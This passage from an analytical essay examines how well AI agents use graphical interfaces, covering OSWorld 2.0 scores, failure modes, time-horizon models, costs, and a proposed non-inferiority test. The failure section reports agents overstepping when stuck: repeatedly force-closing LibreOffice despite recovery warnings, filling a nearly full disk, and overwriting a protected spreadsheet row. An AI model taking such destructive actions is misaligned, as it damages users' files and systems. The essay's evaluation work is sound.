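| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By November 2026 | 27.34% | 62.72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | By November 2026 | 39.25% | 69.56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By November 2026 | 44.33% | 77.67% |

The best full-completion score more than doubled within five months. Agents also got further on the tasks they didn't finish. If Opus 5 completed 44.33% of the tasks, it must have averaged about 60% of the credit on the others to reach 77.67% overall. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives 43%. But an expense claim that is 60% complete usually can't be submitted.

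The leading score, 44.33% for Opus 5, is uncertain. Snorkel AI also lists Opus 5 at 31.43% with the same settings and doesn't explain the difference. The higher score doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, but it does match 43 out of 97, so the run may have left out 11 tasks. If those counted as failures, the score would be 39.8%.

GPT-6 Astra isn't on the leaderboard. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for it, from its own test on an offline set of the tasks. A news report that says Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks has confused the partial score with the share of tasks completed in full. (Agent S3's record on the short tasks in December 2025 was, coincidentally, also 72.6%.) On the leaderboard, agents with partial scores between 68% and 74% completed between 31% and 39% of the tasks in full. If Astra is similar, it probably completed a little over a third of them.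 Aggarwal and colleagues report a higher partial score for Astra, 76.9%, on 52 of the tasks.

Scaffolds and settings can affect scores more than the choice of model does. Muse Spark 1.3 had a partial score of 69.56% on the leaderboard but never more than 34.0% in tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, who used different settings and fewer tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the oldest model in the table, came out in early 2026 and completed about one task in twelve. The agents available at the end of 2025 would therefore probably have completed very few.

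### How agents fail

Yuan and colleagues read many of the runs and concluded that the agents tended to lose track of the job, and that basic clicking and coding were no longer the main problem. Agents forgot a file format that the instructions required, or guessed when they should have asked the user. In a task about a visa document, weaker agents submitted an application without the necessary financial evidence, although they could have asked for it.

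In another task, the agent works through purchase orders while colleagues send messages that change the rules. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one person's approval. Someone checking the work might overlook either error because the spreadsheet would look finished.

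Agents still fail at some tasks because they see only one screenshot at a time, which is the reason Steelman Labs gave. On a travel site, a pop-up moves continuously around the page, so by the time the agent clicks where it saw the close button, the button has moved.

Agents also rarely corrected themselves. Detecting and repairing errors made up less than 7% of the activity of every agent the researchers analysed. Perez-Cruz and Shin had found the same weakness when Claude played Wordle, but an early mistake does more damage when hours of work depend on it.

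Allowing more than 300 steps barely helped. With one action per step, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the tasks within 150 steps, 13% within 300 and 13.9% within 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% at all three limits. Running out of steps therefore can't explain most of the remaining failures.

When agents got stuck, they sometimes took risky steps to continue. One repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio with only about 398 MB of disk space left. The researchers found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs. A full-completion score can miss harmful side effects because its checks cover the requested result, and a separate audit looks for those effects.

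The benchmark also tests more than GUI skill. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which presents a scaffold that adds a command line, the official agents typically had only GUI actions. But an agent can open a terminal with a mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between these and the GUI. A human office worker would presumably do much less of the work in code.

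### Whether small errors add up

A simple explanation for the low scores is that small risks accumulate. If an agent has the same chance *p* of getting each call right, the calls are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task, then its chance of completing a task with *k* calls is:

P(success) = *p*ᵏ

Yuan and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.8's score on the short tasks as 83.5%. With 30 calls per task, this implies:

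*p* = 0.835^(1/30) ≈ 0.994

So an agent that is right 99.4% of the time fails one short task in six. Over 318 calls, its chance of success falls to:

0.994³¹⁸ ≈ 0.15

Opus 4.8 actually completed 20.6%. The prediction of 15% seems close for such a crude model, and that closeness suggests that agents do badly on long tasks simply because the tasks are long.

The match is less impressive on inspection. The 318 calls belong to Opus 4.7, while both success rates belong to Opus 4.8. Yuan and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 in two ways, and the model gets the order of the results wrong:

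| Claude Opus 4.8 | Calls per task | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 190.5 | 32% | 18.5% |
| Several actions at a time | 481.8 | 5.5% | 20.6% |

The agent made two and a half times as many calls in the second run and did slightly better. Some calls carry very little risk, such as the second and third keystrokes in a sequence the agent has already planned, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

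The model's most important omission is that agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that clicks on the wrong menu can close it and try again. If an agent makes a mistake on 3% of its calls but repairs four out of five of them, 0.6% of calls leave a lasting mistake, which again gives a success rate of about 15% over 318 calls. If it repaired nine out of ten, its success rate would rise to about 38%, even though it made as many mistakes. Agents that currently spend little effort on repairs could therefore improve a great deal without clicking more accurately or planning better.

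The model also assumes that failures are random, but this is no longer true of the best agents on short tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks from the original OSWorld. It passed 42 of them every time, two of them four times and six of them never. Its average pass rate was 87.2%. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, Astra would have passed only about 25 tasks all five times and would almost never have failed a task every time. Success depended mostly on the task, as it did in Claude's repeated attempts on the Mac. Some of the six tasks may have faulty checks and others may need something that Astra can't do, but neither problem grows with the number of clicks.

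Faulty checks could change the prediction considerably. Epoch AI's reviewers found serious errors in about a tenth of the original tasks. If these errors had made a tenth of the tasks impossible to pass, Opus 4.8 would have completed about 93% of the others, and the predicted score on the long tasks would rise from 15% to about 45%. The observed 20.6% would then be much worse than length alone can explain. (Some of the errors made tasks easier, so the true effect is probably smaller.)

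Another problem is that the two sets of tasks differ in more than length. The expense claim contains hidden information, a change of plan and a reason to consult the user, and few of the short tasks have any of these. Yuan and colleagues offer some evidence that these features matter apart from length. They grouped the tasks by how long people needed and how well agents scored. Their percentages imply that only nine of the 108 tasks took people less than half an hour. One of those nine was easy for agents and four were hard, with an average partial score below 30%. Nine tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but agents should have found most of them fairly easy if length were the only problem.

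Agents also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that took people less than 45 minutes. Of the agents that the researchers plotted by task length, none exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. Longer tasks may give agents more chances to fail, or they may contain more of the features that agents handle badly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need tasks that differ only in length, such as an expense claim with five receipts and the same claim with fifty.

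### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help, uses task length in another way. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half of the time, where length means how long human professionals need. An agent with a horizon of one hour should complete about half of all one-hour tasks, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. The model behind the measure can be written as:

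P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. With a β of 0.6, which METR treats as typical, each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine existing benchmarks. In March 2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter. If 100 minutes is typical of the first group, their horizon for computer use was only one to two and a half minutes. This supports the sceptics' claim that skill at coding doesn't automatically make an agent good at using graphical interfaces.

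METR also found that horizons for computer use were about two years behind the others but growing about as fast. This finding is closer to Douglas's view that nothing about computer use was fundamentally different.

The estimate for OSWorld is rough, and METR describes its uncertainty about it as high. METR had only the agents' overall scores, so it couldn't check whether they did worse on longer tasks and assumed a β of 0.6. It took the human times from the original paper and lengthened them to allow for the students' failures. It also suggested that poor tools might explain part of the gap, since misplaced clicks were so common in early runs.

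Still, someone could have used the study to make a forecast in 2025. If the horizon was between one and two and a half minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, it would reach 1.6 hours, the time the median OSWorld 2.0 task takes, between about December 2026 and May 2027. If it doubled every seven months, the slow end of METR's range for software, it would take until 2028 or early 2029. The best agent was listed as completing 44.33% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in November 2026, which is near 50% and fits the faster forecast well. The lower listing for the same agent, 31.43%, would put it somewhat further behind.

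METR's model gives a second prediction for Claude Opus 4.8 that doesn't depend on counting calls. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. If every task had the median length for its benchmark, a score of 83.5% on the short tasks and a β of 0.6 would imply 15% on the long ones, the same as the first compounding calculation. The two models make different assumptions, so this agreement is partly luck. Both predictions are a little below the observed 20.6%, so agents did no worse on long tasks than one would expect from their record on short ones.

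A long horizon would still not mean that agents match experienced staff. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it is comparing agents with people who have little context, such as new employees or contractors hired online. Experienced staff have more context. For example, someone who has filed the company's expense claims for years already knows the account codes.

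### Waiting time and cost

Abhyankar and colleagues had found that agents were far slower than people at simple tasks. To find out why, they timed Agent S2 and GTA1 on 39 OSWorld tasks. GTA1 uses a model to generate several possible next steps and a judge to choose one.

Calls to the large model took up about 87% of Agent S2's time, compared with about 3% for taking screenshots and carrying out actions. In one task, the agents had to create a user account with access to a single folder. Agent S2 needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, and GTA1 took almost twice as long.

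GTA1 wasted many of its steps in loops. When asked to make Bing the default search engine, it correctly planned to click on the list of search engines, but the smaller model that chose the coordinates kept pointing at the browser's tabs. GTA1 spent 72 of its 100 steps in ten loops and ran out of steps. One loop lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Across long failed runs, the agent escaped from such loops 54% of the time, abandoned its approach 37% of the time and otherwise hit the step limit. After one bad click, the next was likely to be bad too, contrary to the compounding model's assumption that mistakes are independent.

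OSWorld-Human is best known for finding that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. This range comes from dividing Agent S2's success rate of 41.4% by its efficiency-weighted scores of 15.6% and 9.6%. But these revised scores also include a penalty for steps spent on failed tasks, so the ratios don't measure extra steps alone. Without the penalty, the same agent had scored 28.2%, which suggests it takes about one and a half times as many steps as a person needs. The higher ratio also treats several actions as a single step if a person can perform them without looking at the screen again.

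That grouping predicted well where agents could save time. A spreadsheet task in OSWorld takes a person an average of 13.2 actions, which form 4.5 groups, so an agent that sent each group together could make about a third as many calls to its model. By 2026, leading agents were sending actions in batches. Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra did this, and that limiting it to one action at a time raised its average time on short tasks from 127 to 183 seconds without changing its score.

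They tested many agents on the same type of virtual machine, using 50 of the original tasks and 52 of the long ones. The scores here are all partial scores, and the times and costs are averages that include failed attempts:

| Agent and reasoning setting | Tasks | Partial score | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | Short | 90.8% | 1.5 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | Short | 91.6% | 2.1 | $0.11 |
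| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | Long | 76.9% | 20.6 | $8.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Long | 75.0% | 15.2 | $7.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | Long | 59.9% | 34.2 | $2.91 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | Long | 52.1% | 23.1 | $10.01 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | Long | 28.5% | 80.4 | $5.63 |

On short tasks, the fastest good agents now take about as long as the students, whose median was 112 seconds. On the long tasks, Astra took about a fifth as long as a skilled person. Slowness was a serious objection to agents in 2025, but it no longer applies to the best of them. The long-task comparison somewhat overstates Astra's speed, because an agent also takes less time when it stops with part of the work undone.

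More reasoning can make an agent faster. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, took 492 seconds per short task with reasoning set to low and 268 with it set to medium, where it also scored 24 points higher. On low, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. On the long tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored almost 25 points higher on medium than on low, but high added only 0.3 points and took 49% more time than medium.

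Costs are harder to compare with a person's, because failed attempts also cost money. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 20.6% of the tasks, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $196 per completed task. Paying a person for 1.6 hours costs $32 at $20 an hour and $160 at $100 an hour, so in June 2026 a person was cheaper for most of this work. Three months later, Astra cost about $8 per attempt, or around $25 per completed task if it did complete a third of them. But the user doesn't know in advance which tasks it will complete, so someone also has to be paid to check the results.

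## A test that would settle the question

Most tests so far either used software that developers could practise on or had no human score. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one. In a non-inferiority trial, they decide beforehand how much worse the new drug may be, then check whether the results rule out a larger shortfall. This design fits the phrase "about as well as a human" better than a test of whether agents or humans score higher.

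### Programs and tasks

The word "arbitrary" needs a list to draw from. For their arena, Wang and colleagues took mainstream programs from the Microsoft Store and Snapcraft, a store for Linux software, and popular sites from SimilarWeb's traffic rankings. A test could draw at random from everything on such lists, so that an obscure invoicing program has the same chance as a famous one. No sample can prove that an agent can use every GUI, but a sample can refute it. If 1% of programs defeated the agent, a draw of 500 would almost certainly include at least one of them:

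1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The result should depend only on programs released after the model, so that it can't have practised on them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, show how much familiarity can matter. They had people and an image classifier sort computer-generated objects into classes. On easy trials, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time when it had seen five examples of a class, but only 54.4% of the time when it had seen one. People scored about 95% on both, so a comparison on the familiar classes alone would have made the classifier look nearly equal to people. Testing the agent on a second set of older programs would show how much familiarity helps it.

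Regular users of each program should write the tasks, one per program. Several tasks in the same program would add less information, since an agent that can't navigate the menus would probably fail them all. Reviewers then have to remove tasks that nobody can interpret. Epoch AI found examples in OSWorld. One was a request to check a film collection against "the IMDB Top 30 list", which Epoch couldn't identify. Another was a question about an unwanted start page in Chrome, with no request for the agent to do anything.

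The tasks have to stay private until the test is over. Epoch AI points out that an agent could in theory find OSWorld's files online and download the expected result, though Epoch knows of no case where this has happened. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, includes items on held-back data and on checks for whether a model detects that it is being tested.

### People and conditions

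Claims that AI beats people sometimes rest on very little human data. Cowley and colleagues mention a claim about image recognition that was based on a single person. In their guidance on human baselines in AI evaluation, Wei and colleagues (2025) say researchers should calculate how many participants they need before they start. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, draws on that guidance. Under this standard, researchers should also report the participants' qualifications, how they recruited them, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Participants need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard, because a poorly motivated group makes the AI look better than it is.

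The test needs both newcomers and experienced users. The newcomers would be people who use a computer every day but have never opened the program being tested, and the experienced users would have used it for at least a year. Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team, because they have their own ideas about how to do the task. They also recommend a pilot and a random order of tasks. Bonuses for correct work seem worthwhile. In 19 of 27 comparisons from the pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), average accuracy on maths questions was higher when participants were paid for correct answers, although the gains were small.

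People and agents would get the same written instructions, the same size of screen and one attempt. A limit on steps makes little sense for a person, so both would get a time limit, such as three times as long as people took in the pilot. Researchers should let attempts continue past the limit and report those results separately, or they won't know whether an agent was incapable or just slow. Both could look things up online, as people do with new software, but the people couldn't use AI.

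*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. A rate limit could do the same, so researchers should repeat any attempt interrupted by a service error or, for human participants, a dropped connection.

One arm of the test would compare how well agents and people use graphical interfaces. Both would have only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and the researchers would block the terminal, scripting tools and the browser's developer tools. The other arm would test whether AI can do the work at all, so agents and people could use any method, including code. Each arm would need different people, because anyone who had already done the tasks would remember them.

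Judges who don't know whether a person or an agent did the work would decide whether each result is correct. Even people who watch the same recording can disagree about this. When Wang and colleagues had three people label 100 attempts as correct or incorrect, the labelers' agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two judges should therefore score each result, and a third should settle disagreements.

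### Four separate results

The main comparison would count only fully completed tasks, since partly finished work may be useless. To measure reliability, researchers would run the agent five times on each task and report the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. A person would remember the task, so the closest human equivalent is to have five people from the same group each try it once. The match is inexact because the human results would also reflect differences in skill between people.

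Time and cost should include failed attempts, and cost should also include checking the results. A combined score would hide differences that matter to users. One agent might match people's success rate at ten times the cost, while another might be cheap and fast but fail unpredictably.

### How many attempts the test needs

The researchers first have to choose a margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as "about as well". *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters in practice, which medical researchers can find by asking doctors and patients. Researchers running this test could ask people who would hand their computer work to an agent. A margin of 5 percentage points seems reasonable. If people complete 75% of the tasks, the agent could complete as few as 70%, or one extra failure in every 20 tasks. This is fairly strict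 by medical standards, since *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found an average margin of 8 points among trials that compared percentages.

The test can go wrong in two ways. An agent that really is 5 points worse may pass by luck, and the researchers can limit the chance of this to 5%. An agent that is just as good as people may fail to pass. The chance that it does pass is called the power of the test, and 80% is a common choice. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a standard formula for the size of each group when the two groups are independent. In the one-sided form needed here, with *p*_H and *p*_A as the success rates of humans and agents and *m* as the margin, it is:

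*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*_H(1 − *p*_H) + *p*_A(1 − *p*_A)] / *m*²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% error and the 80% power. If both groups succeed 75% of the time, the calculation is:

*n* = 2.487² × (0.1875 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 928

The test therefore needs about 930 attempts per group, more than two and a half times the number of tasks in OSWorld. With 361 independent attempts per group, an agent exactly as good as people would pass less than half the time.

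Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), in *artbin*, work through a medical example with the same margin, error and power but a 90% success rate in both groups. Their software, which uses a slightly different statistical test, gives 457 patients per group, while the formula above gives 446. The choice of assumptions matters much more than the choice of test:

| Success rate in both groups | Margin | Chance that an agent at the margin passes | Attempts per group |
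|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 928 |
| 90% | 5 points | 5% | 446 |
| 45% | 5 points | 5% | 1,225 |
| 75% | 8 points | 5% | 363 |
| 75% | 5 points | 2.5% | 1,178 |

OSWorld has about the right number of tasks for a test with an 8-point margin. The test would need fewer attempts if the agent were better than people. If the agent succeeded 78% of the time and people 75%, about 350 attempts per group would be enough to show that the agent was no more than 5 points worse.

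These figures assume that every attempt is on a different task. Repeated runs are a poor substitute because the best agents now tend to pass or fail the same tasks each time. For example, GPT-6 Astra's five runs on 50 OSWorld tasks are little better than a single run for estimating its success on other tasks.

Giving both groups the same tasks reduces the number needed. A hard task then counts against both sides, and only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. Let *d* be the share of tasks that only one side completes. If both sides succeed equally often overall, the number of tasks is approximately:

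*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which deals with two medical tests on the same patients, gives an upper limit for this share. For two success rates of 75%, it is:

0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.375

This is the share to expect if the agent's results have nothing to do with people's, and it leads back to 928. The more the two sides find the same tasks hard, the fewer tasks the test needs:

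| Tasks that only one side completes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 37.5% | 928 |
| 25% | 619 |
| 20% | 495 |
| 15% | 371 |
| 10% | 248 |

The researchers won't know the share in advance, but they can estimate it halfway through without learning which side is ahead, and add tasks if necessary. Some participants will also drop out, leaving tasks with only the agent's result. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for such incomplete pairs.

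If the share is 20%, 500 tasks are enough. One human group would need about 16 hours in total to attempt them all at OSWorld's median of 112 seconds per task. At the 1.6 hours per task typical of OSWorld 2.0, that would take about 800 hours and cost $16,000 at $20 an hour. Long tasks may also need a larger sample because success rates near 50% make results more variable.

The researchers should also name the agents before they start. If 20 agents were each exactly 5 points worse than people and their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed by luck.

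### Judging the past deadlines

Researchers can still test agents from the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 if the models remain available. Wang and colleagues did something close to this, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 alongside models from 2025. It completed 35.8% of users' requests, far fewer than the best 2025 model, and would almost certainly fail the test. It is harder to predict how late-2025 agents, such as UiPath's with Claude Opus 4.5, would do.

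One advantage of testing old models is that any program released after them is new to them. The main difficulty is access, because only the company can run a closed model it has withdrawn, so it would have to cooperate and let outsiders supervise. Researchers can always run models with published weights, but these may not have been the best of their time.

An old model may do much better in a scaffold built a year later, so researchers should run it twice, once with the best scaffold published before the deadline and once with the best one available now. The first run would measure what an agent could do at the time, and the second would measure what the model could have done with better engineering. Traders on the 2024 market disagreed about which of these should count, and one said that building special tools would go against the spirit of the question.

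Even the older scaffold may need repairs before it runs on current systems, and those repairs can improve it. The test would also measure times and costs with today's hardware and prices, so it couldn't show whether an agent was fast or affordable in 2025.

### Which results would decide it

*Through the looking glass* explains that a new treatment passes a non-inferiority trial if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the groups lies above the margin. A 5% one-sided error rate calls for a 90% interval. On 500 shared tasks with different results on 20% of them, that interval extends about 3.3 points in each direction. With a 5-point margin, an agent would pass if it scored no more than 1.7 points below people, and it would be clearly worse if it scored more than 8.3 points below them. Anything in between, such as UiPath's 5.3-point gap on OSWorld, would be undecided.

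For the GUI claim, the optimists would be right about a deadline if an agent from that time passed against newcomers on new programs, using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. It would presumably pass on older programs too, since it could have practised on those. The sceptics would be right if every leading agent from that time was clearly worse, even on short tasks. Several other results would leave the two sides divided:

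| Result | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| The agent passes on older programs but not on new ones | Whether "arbitrary" includes unfamiliar software |
| It passes only when it can use code | Whether the question is about GUIs or finished work |
| It matches newcomers but not regular users | Which human counts |
| It passes on short tasks but not on long ones | How much work an agent has to do without help |
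| It passes only with a later scaffold | Whether an ability that nobody could use at the time counts |

They could still disagree about what matters, but they would no longer be arguing about what agents can do.

### The January 2024 question, rewritten

A question about products can be reasonable. Manifold's *Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI be released by an established tech firm* was explicitly about whether consumers could use such a system without much trouble. The January 2024 market was meant to measure ability, but its blindfold test depended on whether a suitable voice interface existed.

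A question about ability needs somebody to run the test. Manifold's *Will AI be able to generate an interactive web front-end*, another question about the end of 2024, ended in a partial resolution. One reason was that nobody had built a suitable benchmark, and another was that traders couldn't try OpenAI's o3, which looked promising. A better version of the GUI question would deal with both problems in advance:

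*By the end of 2024, will an AI agent exist that can operate unfamiliar software through its GUI about as well as a person who is new to that software?*

1. The developer must fix the model and scaffold by 31 December 2024. The agent doesn't have to be on sale, and its developer may run it under independent supervision. It receives written instructions and needs no voice interface.
2. An independent team names up to three agents before the test. It draws 500 programs and websites at random from published lists, all of them first released in 2025 and after the models. Regular users write one task for each, which a regular user can finish within ten minutes.
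3. At least 100 adults who use a computer daily attempt the tasks in programs they have never used. The team pays them a bonus for correct results.
4. People and agents get the same instructions, time limit and access to online help, and one attempt per task. They use only a screen, mouse and keyboard. Judges don't know who did the work.
5. The question resolves YES if the 90% confidence interval for any named agent's success rate minus the human rate lies entirely above −5 points. It resolves NO if the interval for every named agent lies entirely below −5 points.
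6. If neither happens, the team adds another 500 tasks and applies the same rules to all 1,000. If the result is still undecided, or if nobody has completed the test by the end of 2026, the question is void and traders get their money back.
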